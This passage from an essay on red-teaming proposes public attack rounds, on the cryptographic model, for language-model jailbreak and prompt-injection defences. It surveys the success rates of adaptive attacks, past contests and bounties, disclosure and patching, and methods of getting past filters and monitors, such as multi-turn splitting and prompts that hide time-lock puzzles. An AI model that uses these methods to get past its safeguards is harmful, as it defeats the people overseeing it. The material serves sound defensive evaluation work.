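The fullest comparison of attackers is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, later presented at the USENIX Security conference. They had four methods for attacking the 12 defences: gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, search and a contest for human attackers. They used whichever they thought most likely to work on each defence, so no defence faced all four. The table gives the best automated result for each defence.

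| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised text to the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Diverts internal states during harmful output | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
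| StruQ | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
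| MELON | Compares the model's actions with those in a second, harmless run | Search | 95% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's. This accuracy was about as high as with no defence. The figures for the four filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The results depended heavily on the underlying model. Spotlighting reduced the success rate of search against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but had almost no effect on the other three models. If a round tests a defence on only one model, its organisers could easily mistake the model's strength for the defence's.

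The 12 defences were also not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would certainly have failed in most of the test scenarios. Those designs make the agent less useful, since they suit only a limited set of tasks, but leaving them out means the study does not show that every kind of defence fails.

The human contest offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant in an agent's data, submitted it and watched what the agent did. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, which gave people a reason to keep improving attacks that already worked.

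On the 29 scenarios that both attacked, the human attackers collectively succeeded on 100% and the search program on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the program had one run of at most 800 queries. If a second run had an independent 69% chance on each scenario, at least one of the two runs would succeed on about 90% of them. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

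A large group of people found attacks that the program missed, but a typical participant did no better than the program. This is a good reason to open a round to anyone, since organisers cannot easily tell beforehand who the best attackers will be.

Contests of this kind are better at showing that an attack exists than at measuring how hard it is to find. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. This is probably because different people attempted the two challenges, or because people came to the defended one with more practice, since a filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack.

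The attack phase also has to last long enough. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement learning attacker failed almost completely at first. Midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. If organisers had stopped the attack early, they would have wrongly concluded that the defence was strong.

### AI agents as attackers

A reinforcement learning attacker still needs someone to build it and to choose how it scores its attempts. AI agents can do more of this work. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether agents could break defences for image classifiers without human help. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of simplified, homework-style defences but only 37% of defences from real research. Results on the simplified defences were a poor guide to results on the real ones. Claude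 Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the simplified defences (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real ones and Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%.

These figures are for models from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. Less than a year later, the agents in *Claudini* wrote better attack programs than researchers had published, and the break of HAWK came a few months after that. The gap between exercises and real defences is still a useful warning for organisers. Before they count an agent's failure as evidence, they should check that the agent can break real defences with known weaknesses.

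In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested 21 scenarios in which an attacking model saw the target's earlier responses and could change its approach over 15 rounds. The target had no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0% within 15 rounds.

Part of that rise would have happened without adaptation, since an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. To isolate the benefit of adapting, a tester would have to compare the adaptive attacker with a non-adaptive one given the same 15 attempts.

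Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The targets also had different weaknesses. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4, although the two had fairly similar rates overall. Organisers who can afford only a few hundred more attempts would probably do better to add another attacking model than to run the same one for longer.

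Adaptive attacks matter most against the models that developers have defended best. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive. The testers counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it, so judge error probably explains little of this result. FAR.AI's leaderboard, where Claude Fable 5 did so well, did not include adaptive attacks.

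A round should therefore use both people and agents. The organisers can run several agents first and publish the agents' findings, so that human attackers do not spend time rediscovering them. The organisers will also need the companies that make the strongest models to let registered attackers use those models for this work, since the models' safeguards may otherwise block it.

### Contests already held

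Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) proposed a contest of this kind for machine learning well before chatbots became common. Their paper, *Fraternal Twins*, compared attacks on machine learning with attacks on digital watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify the owner of an image. Watermarking researchers had held public contests, such as Break Our Watermarking System, that exposed weaknesses and led to stronger schemes. The proposed contest would be similar, with several episodes that each gave attackers a different level of knowledge.

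*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest closest to a cryptographic round, held in 2024 at SaTML, a machine learning security conference. Each defending team had to stop a model from revealing a six-character secret in its instructions. A defence could combine extra instructions, a filter written as a program and a filter that used a language model. Of 163 registered teams, 39 submitted 72 defences. The organisers accepted the 44 that still let the model answer unrelated questions properly.

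The organisers then froze the defences and opened them to attack. Attackers could first practise without limit on copies with random secrets. In the scored stage each defence had one fixed secret, and a team had ten guesses at it. A team that found the secret after $c$ chats scored

$$\big(\max(0,\ 1050 - 50c) + b\big) \times 0.85^{\,n},$$

where $b$ is a bonus of up to 200 points for being among the first, and $n$ is the number of teams that broke the defence. Suppose a team was the first to break a defence and used three chats. It would score 935 points if nobody else succeeded, but only about 217 if nine other teams did. The rule therefore directed effort towards the hardest defences, which an organiser needs because a defence that nobody bothers to attack looks strong.

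Attackers broke all 44 defences. This took 137,063 chats, of which 4% succeeded, and only 35 teams broke anything. The best attackers worked out how each defence operated, for instance by identifying the decoy secrets that many defenders had planted. Two of the three winning attack teams had also built winning defences. As in cryptography, designing defences seems to help people learn to break them.

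In Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, which began its tournaments in January 2025, five university teams built automated attackers and five built safe coding assistants. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, reports that each attacker held 200 conversations with each assistant, or 5,000 conversations per tournament. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote insecure code or helped with a cyberattack. A program checked for insecure code, and three human experts voted on whether the assistant had helped with a cyberattack.

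A defender's score was its success rate multiplied by the fourth power of its usefulness relative to the original model. In the first tournament, one assistant stopped 87.1% of attacks but kept only 74.7% of its usefulness, so its score fell to 27.1. Under this rule, a defender that refused everything would score badly. By the third tournament, every assistant kept at least 95% of its usefulness.

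Attackers complained that they could not learn enough about each opponent in 200 conversations. Amazon therefore added 200 unscored conversations before each later tournament. In these, an attacking program could adapt automatically, but its designers could not change it.

Gray Swan, the company behind circuit breakers, runs the largest public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest Gray Swan held in March and April 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got every model to break its rules in every kind of scenario. AI judges first decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and experts from the institute heard appeals.

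One model joined late, and the success rate of attacks on it may be too high because attackers had already practised on the others. All the targets in a round should open on the same day.

A later contest on the same platform dealt with a related bias, which is that participants may attack whichever model is listed first. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers gave each of 13 models a different random name for every participant and listed the models in order of those names, so attacks on the first model listed were spread evenly across all 13.

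These contests now take place regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six between late 2025 and August 2026 and describes a three-week bounty that several AI companies are sponsoring for attacks on agents in real products.

Anthropic has run narrower bounties. One offered money for universal jailbreaks that would get past its classifiers, which are filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies on self-reported hours, so it may be too high. For a later version of the filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a jailbreak had to work on eight harmful questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from the same model without safeguards.

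| Contest | Target | What attackers could see | Who decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | 44 frozen defences | Inputs and outputs | Exact match with the secret |
| Amazon Nova, 2025 | Five assistants, revised between tournaments | Inputs and outputs | A program and three experts |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | 22 models with hidden names | Inputs, outputs and the agent's actions | AI judges, with appeals to experts |
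| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Models with and without defences | Inputs, outputs and the agent's actions | A program, with appeals to people |
| Anthropic, 2026 | One model with filters | Inputs and outputs | An AI judge with a marking scheme |

Each contest had some features of a cryptographic round. SaTML came closest to having a fixed target and an exact test of success, but nobody relied on its defences because they existed only for the contest. Anthropic's bounties tested a defence that mattered and came closest to having a stated claim, because they defined a universal jailbreak in advance. Gray Swan attracted the most attackers and included some models before their release, when a developer could still fix them.

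None of these rounds gave attackers a full specification of the defence at the start, whereas a cryptographic round begins with one. Breaking a defence also did not determine whether people should keep using it. At SaTML and in the Nova challenge, a break only affected the rankings.

The prizes were also modest for the skill involved. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI may now pay that sum for one exceptional critical finding. This is slightly more than Gray Swan's whole prize pool. Cryptographers attack schemes largely for the credit. A round for model defences could offer the same reward by publishing good attacks under the attackers' names, but that depends on how much the organisers can safely disclose.

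### What attackers may know

Organisers of existing contests hid the design for several reasons. Hiding model names makes comparisons between models fairer. Amazon built a new model for its challenge because attackers would soon have recognised an open one and could have used its weights. Secrecy also encourages attacks that work on many systems, since attackers cannot tailor an attack to a design they have not seen.

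A test of a particular defence needs attacks tailored to it, though. MELON, for example, stopped 24% of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues made without knowledge of the defence, but only 5% of those they made with a full description. Keeping the design secret would have made MELON look almost five times as effective.

Human participants in the same study did not know whether a defence was present. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of their submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. They still produced 69 successful attacks on MELON across all the models, so the 0.4% alone makes the defence look stronger than it is. The study does not show how the same people would have done with a description of the defence.

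Organisers should publish the design, but can do so in stages, as Quiring and colleagues suggested. Attackers would start with only a chat window, then get a full description and the code, and some would finally get the weights. If the success rate rises sharply once attackers have the description, the defence was relying on secrecy. Some of the rise will come from practice, so the organisers should bring in new attackers at each stage and compare their success rate with that of attackers who have been there from the start.

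The weights are the hardest part to share, because a language model has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which stays secret when everything else is public. If attackers find a serious weakness during the round, the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

When a developer plans to release a model's weights anyway, the attack round should take place before the release. A limited group of testers could work with the weights on the organisers' computers without being able to copy them. This is less open than a cryptographic round, and selecting testers will exclude some good attackers, but it finds weaknesses while a fix can still reach every user.

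If a model will stay private, the developer could publish the weights of a small model trained with the same defence. Attackers could study the small model's gradients and then try their methods on the private model through the ordinary interface. The small model would serve much the same purpose as HAWK-256, though nobody could prove how the difficulty of an attack grows with model size. If attackers failed to break the private model this way, that would be weaker evidence for the defence than if they had failed with access to the private model's weights.

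### What to publish about the attacks

Breaking a cryptographic candidate harms nobody because no one is using the scheme yet, but a successful jailbreak may work immediately on models that millions of people use. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, attacks that broke the more robust models tended to work on the others too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. Selected attacks also succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest. Publishing an attack on one test model can therefore expose many others, including some whose developers are unaware of the round.

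The outputs can be dangerous as well, because a convincing demonstration that a model helps with biological weapons may contain the help that the defence should have blocked. Some people may join a bounty to get that help. Anthropic screened the queries in its bounty data for participants who seemed to be using the programme for something other than testing.

Nasr and colleagues published their methods along with examples. They argue that keeping attacks secret is more dangerous than publishing them, since developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. This is a strong argument for publishing the result and the method, but a weaker one for publishing every working attack text, because outsiders can learn that a defence fails without having a ready-made way to exploit it.

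Other researchers have made different disclosure choices depending on the content. Debenedetti and colleagues released every chat from their contest, reasoning that attacks on a six-character secret carried little risk. *Claudini* released its attack programs. Gray Swan planned to release test cases but keep its leaderboard private, to limit misuse and stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks.

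Private notice is the usual alternative. Anthropic used it when it told HAWK's designers of the weakness in their scheme about a month before publishing. Private notice gives the developer time to respond, but without later publication, the developer could quietly fix one symptom and keep advertising the original success rate, and outsiders would never learn that the claim had failed. It also doesn't help other developers with the same weakness unless the organisers notify them too.

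Delayed publication avoids most of this. On the day a judge confirms a break, the organisers could tell the developer everything and tell the public which version failed, on how many requests, what the attack cost and what class of attack it was. After a fixed period, say 90 days, they would publish the method. The period should not depend on the developer finding a fix, because a developer could then postpone publication indefinitely. For weapons and other severe harms, the organisers would never publish the outputs, and might also withhold the exact text of the attacks if it still worked on other models.

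Attackers need proof that they were first, even while the attack is secret. The organisers could publish a fingerprint of each submission, made with a hash function, on the day it arrives. If the attacker had added random characters to the submission, nobody could recover the attack from the fingerprint. Anyone could later check that the published submission matches the fingerprint.

Withholding some material weakens the round because outsiders cannot check a break they cannot repeat. Independent reviewers with access to the full record would have to confirm it instead. This problem hardly arose in the SaTML contest because the secrets were harmless. That is another reason to run part of a round on a harmless stand-in goal, where all the material can be published.

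### Patching and re-testing

When someone breaks a cryptographic candidate, its designers withdraw it or submit a revised version at a set time. A language model's developer can respond within hours by adding the successful attack to the training data or to a filter's list of examples. Users need this protection, but it makes the next test's result hard to interpret because the developer has already seen some of the attacks used in it.

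A patch overfits when it blocks the published examples but doesn't fix the weakness they exploit. Suppose an attack hides a harmful request inside a longer, harmless task. A filter trained on 50 examples of this attack may learn only the particular tasks or phrases in them, since these are enough to recognise all 50. An attacker who picks another task would then succeed as before, even though the success rate on the original examples has fallen to zero.

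The Nova challenge shows that patching helps but has limits. Defenders trained on attacks from earlier tournaments, and simple attacks that had once worked often failed. *RedTWIZ* (2025), one attacking team's account of its system of the same name, reports scores of 27.8% in the first tournament and 34.9% in the second. The team then refined its methods further but scored only 12.3% in the third, which it attributed to defenders adapting to known attacks.

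Yet the best attacker in the third tournament scored 55.9%, higher than anyone had in the first two. Four attackers succeeded against the second-placed defender 0%, 1%, 1% and 18% of the time, but the fifth succeeded 65.5% of the time. Resisting four attackers is therefore weak evidence that a defender will resist the next. The average of 17.1% also made this defender look safer than it was, because a real attacker would use the method that worked. Nearly all of the fifth attacker's successes were insecure code rather than help with cyberattacks, so they don't show that the assistant would readily help a criminal.

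Sahai and colleagues also noticed that more successful attacks gave defenders more examples to train on, so rankings swung widely from one tournament to the next. This gave teams a reason to save their best methods for the end. Sahai and colleagues suggest holding tournaments more often and averaging the results. A bonus for the first break, as at SaTML, would also help. So would freezing the target, because attackers would then lose nothing by reporting early.

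To protect users during the test, a developer can patch the model it serves to the public while the organisers keep a frozen copy for registered attackers. Results on the frozen copy would then all refer to one known version. A patched model would count as a new version, with a published list of changes, and attacks that failed against the old version would not count as evidence that the new one is secure. As at NIST, the new version would enter the round only at set times.

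The organisers should then re-test the new version in three ways. The easiest is to repeat the old attacks, which shows whether the patch does what the developer intended. Almost any patch will pass this test, so it is only a minimum.

A better test uses successful attacks that the developer has not seen. Suppose 12 people produced 60 successful attacks on the frozen copy. The organisers could give the developer the attacks from eight of them and hold back the rest. If the patch cuts the success rate to 5% on the attacks it was trained on but only to 70% on the others, it has mostly learned to recognise examples. The organisers have to split the attacks by attacker, because people reuse their own material. The 5,461 successful chats at SaTML had only 408 different openings, judging by their first 20 characters, so a random split would have put near-copies on both sides.

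Holding attacks back from the developer leaves users exposed for longer. A delay of a few weeks is reasonable if the model is not yet in use or the harm is minor. If a model that is already public gives dangerous help, the organisers should send the developer every attack immediately and rely on new attackers for the re-test.

New attackers are the most important part of retesting a patched defence. They should get a full description of the patch and the same budget as in the original test, because a patch is itself a defence and someone may be able to design an attack around it. If an attacker refuted a claim for $1,000, the developer should have to show that the patched version withstands at least $1,000 of new, adaptive attack effort before restoring the claim.

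The organisers also have to repeat the usefulness test, since the easiest patch is to refuse anything that resembles the attack. After the second Nova tournament, Amazon began disguising some of its harmless coding problems with simple techniques borrowed from the attackers, so that defenders would lose points for refusing them. Its staff struggled to keep up as the attacks changed, and they recommend that attacking teams help write such tests. Organisers could require anyone who submits a new attack method to supply a few harmless requests in the same style.

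Some developers may claim that fast patching is part of their defence. A frozen copy cannot test this, so the organisers would need a separate stage in which the developer may patch the live system while attackers continue. They could report the number of days in a month when at least one universal jailbreak worked. A developer who fixes each jailbreak within hours could do well on this measure even if attackers keep finding more, provided the attackers report them. Criminals would not report theirs, so the organisers should also let some attackers keep a working method secret until the month ends, and count the days when the developer failed to notice it.

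## Reading the result when attacks succeed or fail

A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. If an attacker exceeds the stated success rate within the stated access and budget, and others can confirm the result, the developer's claim is false no matter how many other attackers failed. Failed attacks cannot prove the claim true. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and nobody can try them all. According to Nasr and colleagues, a test can at most fail to prove that the defence is broken.

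Failure is still evidence, and its strength depends on the attackers. Let $w$ be the chance, before the round, that the defence has a weakness that would refute the claim within the budget. Let $d$ be the chance that these attackers would find such a weakness if it existed. If they find nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls to

$$\frac{w(1-d)}{w(1-d) + (1-w)}.$$

Suppose $w$, the probability before the round that the defence has a weakness, is 80%, which is not too pessimistic given the record of past defences. If $d$, the probability that the attackers would find an existing weakness, is 90%, their failure lowers the probability of a weakness to 29%. If $d$ is only 30%, their failure lowers it to 74%. Organisers can only guess at $w$, but they can partly measure $d$ and can raise it by recruiting better attackers.

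### Why cryptographers trust a survivor

Cryptographers have the same problem, and they address it partly by allowing time for attacks. Even several years may not be enough. Judson and Feigenbaum describe how Rainbow, a signature scheme in NIST's earlier competition, was weakened by a series of attacks. In the third round a new attack cut its security by a factor of about $2^{20}$, and its designers argued that it still met NIST's requirements. Ward Beullens then broke it in about 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE was broken using a result from algebraic geometry that had been available for decades.

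Companies replace their models every few months, so attackers rarely have long to study the defences of any one version. Researchers can study a method such as circuit breakers for years, but they still need to test each new model trained with it.

Cryptographers also base many schemes on the same assumptions about which problems are hard. One is the Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which concerns a suitable number system with a fixed element $g$ and two secret numbers, $x$ and $y$. It says that no practical algorithm that is given $g^x$ and $g^y$ can tell $g^{xy}$ from a random element. Nobody has proved this, but many schemes come with a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also refute an assumption of this kind. Judson and Feigenbaum stress that people can study such an assumption without knowing what it is for. Decades of failed attempts to refute it therefore support every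 scheme that relies on it, including new ones.

Model defences have nothing comparable. Circuit breakers rely on the assumption that a model can write harmful content only through internal states like those in the training examples. Whether this holds depends on the model, the examples and the definition of harm, so a test on Llama 3 is weak evidence about another model. Multi-turn attacks have already cast doubt on this assumption.

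### What the proofs assume

Some model defences have theorems, but each theorem covers only attacks of a certain form. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the responses. Its theorem assumes that the attack depends on a suffix that stops working once enough characters change. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a set limit, and runs a filter on every shortened version. If the attacker's suffix is no longer than that limit, one version is the original harmful request. The defence is then at least as likely to catch the attack as the filter is to catch that request on its own.

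Both theorems suit GCG, which adds a fragile string of odd tokens. They don't cover a role-play written in fluent English, where the attack is spread through the whole text. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tried 100 fluent jailbreaks on six open models. The average success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with Erase-and-Check. Erasing more of the prompt made no difference. These results don't contradict the theorems. The jailbreaks came from public sources and nobody had adapted them to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

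The same study tested a monitor that adds up evidence of harm over a conversation into a running score. Its stopping rule is provably close to optimal if harmful turns raise the score on average. When attackers split a request into four innocent-looking turns, the score barely rose, and the monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

A majority vote has its own condition, which Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, state clearly. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the model refuses one randomly altered copy of the attack. To refuse with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ after a vote over $N$ copies, it is enough that

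$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

With 100 copies and a target of 99%, $\alpha$ must be at least 65%, so the guarantee applies only to attacks whose altered copies already fail most of the time. If an attacker finds a prompt whose altered copies the model refuses only 40% of the time, voting over 100 copies lowers the chance of refusal from 40% to about 3%, because at least half of the copies must produce a refusal.

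Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, offer a certificate against any attacker who changes at most a certain number of tokens in a given prompt and cannot touch the template around it. Their defence hides a random part of the prompt in each of many copies and takes a vote. A copy that hides all the changed tokens looks the same to the model as before the attack. If the prompt has $N$ tokens, each copy shows $k$ of them and the attacker changes $r$, this happens with probability

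$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

The published theorem certifies a verdict if its lead in the vote, as a share of all copies, is more than $1 - 2\rho$, but the proof ends with a stricter condition, $2 - 2\rho$. In the recommended setting, each copy shows 70% of the tokens, so $\rho$ is 0.3 for a single changed token. The theorem then requires a lead of more than 0.4, while the proof requires more than 1.4, which is impossible. The proof's condition is the correct one, because a changed token appears in 70% of the copies, and if it flips the verdict in all of them, the flipped verdict wins the vote. This setting therefore cannot certify even one token change, although Cheng and colleagues report a median of eight certified changes.

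Showing the model only 10% of the tokens would allow a certificate for up to six changes, but it lowers the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.9% to 34.2%. The defence may still be useful, since it cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, but that is an ordinary test result and should be checked with adaptive attacks like any other.

Developers should therefore submit a theorem and its assumptions together to a public round, and attackers should be free to target both. Even a correct certificate of this type covers changes only to prompts that somebody has already checked. Carlini and colleagues made this point about image classifiers and concluded that such proofs do not make a defence provably correct in the way a cryptographic algorithm can be.

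### Cryptographic limits on filters

Other theorems show what filters cannot do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to construct models that no efficient outside filter can make safe. Shafi Goldwasser, a co-author, also helped define the attack that signature schemes must resist.

The main result uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long series of steps to solve. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ways, so an attacker can hide a puzzle containing a harmful request in the choice of wording. The model has time to solve the puzzle and obeys the request, while a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. The table lists this result and three related ones. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and "polynomial time" roughly means any practical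 amount of computation.

| What the filter screens | Cryptographic assumption | Filters covered | Model constructed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Much faster than the model | Solves the puzzle and obeys the hidden request |
| Prompts | One-way functions exist | Any that run in polynomial time | Shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption exists | Any that run in polynomial time | Has a public key that the attacker uses |
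| Outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist | Efficient ones, even if slower than the model | Gives harmful outputs that look like another model's ordinary ones |

The result on output filters also assumes a standard of harm that the filter cannot access directly. Ball and colleagues accept that their models may behave in contrived ways, but point out that attacks on cryptographic systems have often looked contrived before someone used them.

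These theorems rule out a general proof that every model has a good filter that takes little compute. They don't show that any particular filter on a particular model will fail, so they can't replace an attack round. They also don't cover defences that use the model's internal states, which Timm and colleagues recommend as one layer among several.

### No successes in 1,000 trials

Where there is no proof, people often fall back on counting failures. Suppose that testers draw 1,000 attacks at random from a large pool and none works. If a share $p$ of the pool works, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that to 5% and solving gives

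$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

If $n$ trials produce no successful attack, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about $3/n$, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3%, which in a pool of $10^8$ variants would still be about 300,000 working attacks.

FAR.AI's test of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried 1,000 random attacks from a pool of over $10^8$ and found no universal jailbreaks. The testers divided the attacks about equally among 23 core strategies, such as asking the model to fill gaps in a fictitious manual, and drew at random within each. The 0.3% bound therefore applies to an attacker who picks a strategy at random and then a random variant of it, not to the fraction of the whole pool that works. Some strategies may have many more variants than others. About 43 failed attacks within one strategy give an upper bound of 6.7%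 on that strategy's success rate, so if it made up nearly the whole pool, the pool could contain millions of working attacks.

The judge's errors add more doubt, since it missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. If it missed that many everywhere, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the recorded 75% that counts as universal. The real effect is probably smaller, since hundreds of attacks on Grok 4.5 passed the threshold. Still, some attacks could work most of the time even when the result is "no universal jailbreak found".

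Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to get their lower bound of $14,200 on the average cost of a jailbreak. A lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of candidates work, a random search takes about 333 attempts on average but has a 10% chance of succeeding within the first 35.

These bounds don't apply to an attacker who searches instead of sampling. Suppose a variant consists of 27 yes-or-no choices and only one of the 134 million combinations works. A thousand random draws would almost certainly miss it. But if the model's responses show whether each choice helps, an attacker needs only about 28 attempts. The same kind of search works against the cipher that revealed how many bits of a guessed key were correct.

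An attacker who knows which techniques seldom help also has an advantage over one who draws attacks at random, as FAR.AI's experienced attacker showed. The bound limits how common working attacks are, but an attacker who searches needs to find only one.

### Controls for a failed attack

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence works if the same attack succeeds where it is expected to. The simplest control is to run the attack on the undefended model with the same requests and budget. Pratap and colleagues found that four of their six models refused all 100 jailbreaks without any defence. If testers had added a defence to one of those models and reported zero successes, the result would not have shown whether the defence worked.

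Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the protective part of a defence while keeping any other changes that came with it. For circuit breakers, the organisers could train a copy of the model in the same way but replace the harmful examples with harmless text. If attacks fail on this copy too, something other than the defence is stopping them, such as a badly formatted prompt.

Attackers should also be given weakened versions of the defence. Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers for 150 steps, so the organisers could train versions for 25, 50 and 100 steps, or leave one category of harm out of the training examples. If an attack can't break even the 25-step version, its failure on the full version is little evidence that the defence works.

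The organisers can also plant weaknesses without telling the attackers where they are. The share that the attackers find is an estimate of $d$, the chance that they would find a real one. The estimate is rough. Even if they find all ten planted weaknesses, the 95% lower bound on $d$ is only 74%. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too high.

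The attackers' log should record their spending, the settings of each method, and their reasons for stopping. Otherwise a reader can't tell three months of serious work from an afternoon's attempt that ended with a report that nothing worked, as Claude's first attempts on AES did.

Finally, the organisers should extend the curve of attack success against cost until it levels off, then spend any remaining budget on attackers who use different methods. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds on it. Two attacks that each work on 10% of requests may together break 20%, since an attacker can try both.

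### Why weakened defences give no safety margin

Attacks on reduced-round AES measure the full cipher's safety margin because the cipher repeats the same operation each round. An attacker who can break six rounds has to extend the attack through one more round to break seven.

Each training step adjusts the whole model, so a circuit breaker model trained for 100 steps is not a component of one trained for 150. Extra steps may add nothing once the harmful states are at right angles to their old directions. More training can also make a model easier to attack, as Ehghaghi and colleagues found with the later stages of Tulu 3. If attackers break the 100-step version but not the 150-step version, we can't conclude that a margin of 50 steps remains, or tell how much work those steps add. The weakened versions are useful for checking the attackers, but they give little warning that the full defence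 is about to fail.

### A model verdict

The following verdict is an illustration. The defence is an imaginary successor to circuit breakers, and all the figures are invented.

| Part | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers using text get forbidden answers to at most 10% of 200 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model usefully answers at least 90% of 400 harmless requests |
| Target | Version 1.2 of the model, frozen for the round |
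| Access | Paid queries, a full description of the defence, and the weights of a small model trained the same way |
| Budget | $100,000 and three months, including expert time and AI agents |
| Best attack | A multi-turn method that broke 6 requests; all attacks together broke 9 (4.5%), and people confirmed each success |
| Usefulness | 372 useful answers (93%) |
| Controls | The same attackers broke 188 of the 200 requests on the undefended model and 122 on a version with a third of the training; they found 8 of 10 planted weaknesses; the last $30,000 broke no new requests |
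| Outside the claim | A trusted tester with the weights broke all 200 requests by changing embeddings |
| Remaining doubt | The attackers missed two planted weaknesses, and the small model may differ from the real one in ways that matter |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model or a much stronger attacking agent appears |
| Result | Not refuted at this budget |

If the starting figure is 80%, as before, and $d$ is also 80%, there would still be a 44% chance of an undiscovered weakness serious enough to refute the claim. That is a large improvement on 80% after three months of work, and a second round with different attackers could lower it further.

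The developer could honestly advertise that attackers with this access and budget did not refute the claim. It could not say "the defence is secure" or "95.5% of attacks fail", because the result covers only these attackers and the 4.5% is a share of requests, not attacks. If the 200 requests are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for similar requests is roughly 2% to 8%. This does not support the claim that "at most 8% of requests are vulnerable", because the interval accounts for chance in which requests were chosen but not for attacks that nobody tried.

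The developer also could not say that a break would cost more than $100,000, because that is only what these attackers spent, and someone with a better idea might need $500. Saying "circuit breakers work" would extend a result about one version of one model to a whole family of defences. Saying the weights are safe to release would be false, since the embedding attack succeeded on every request.
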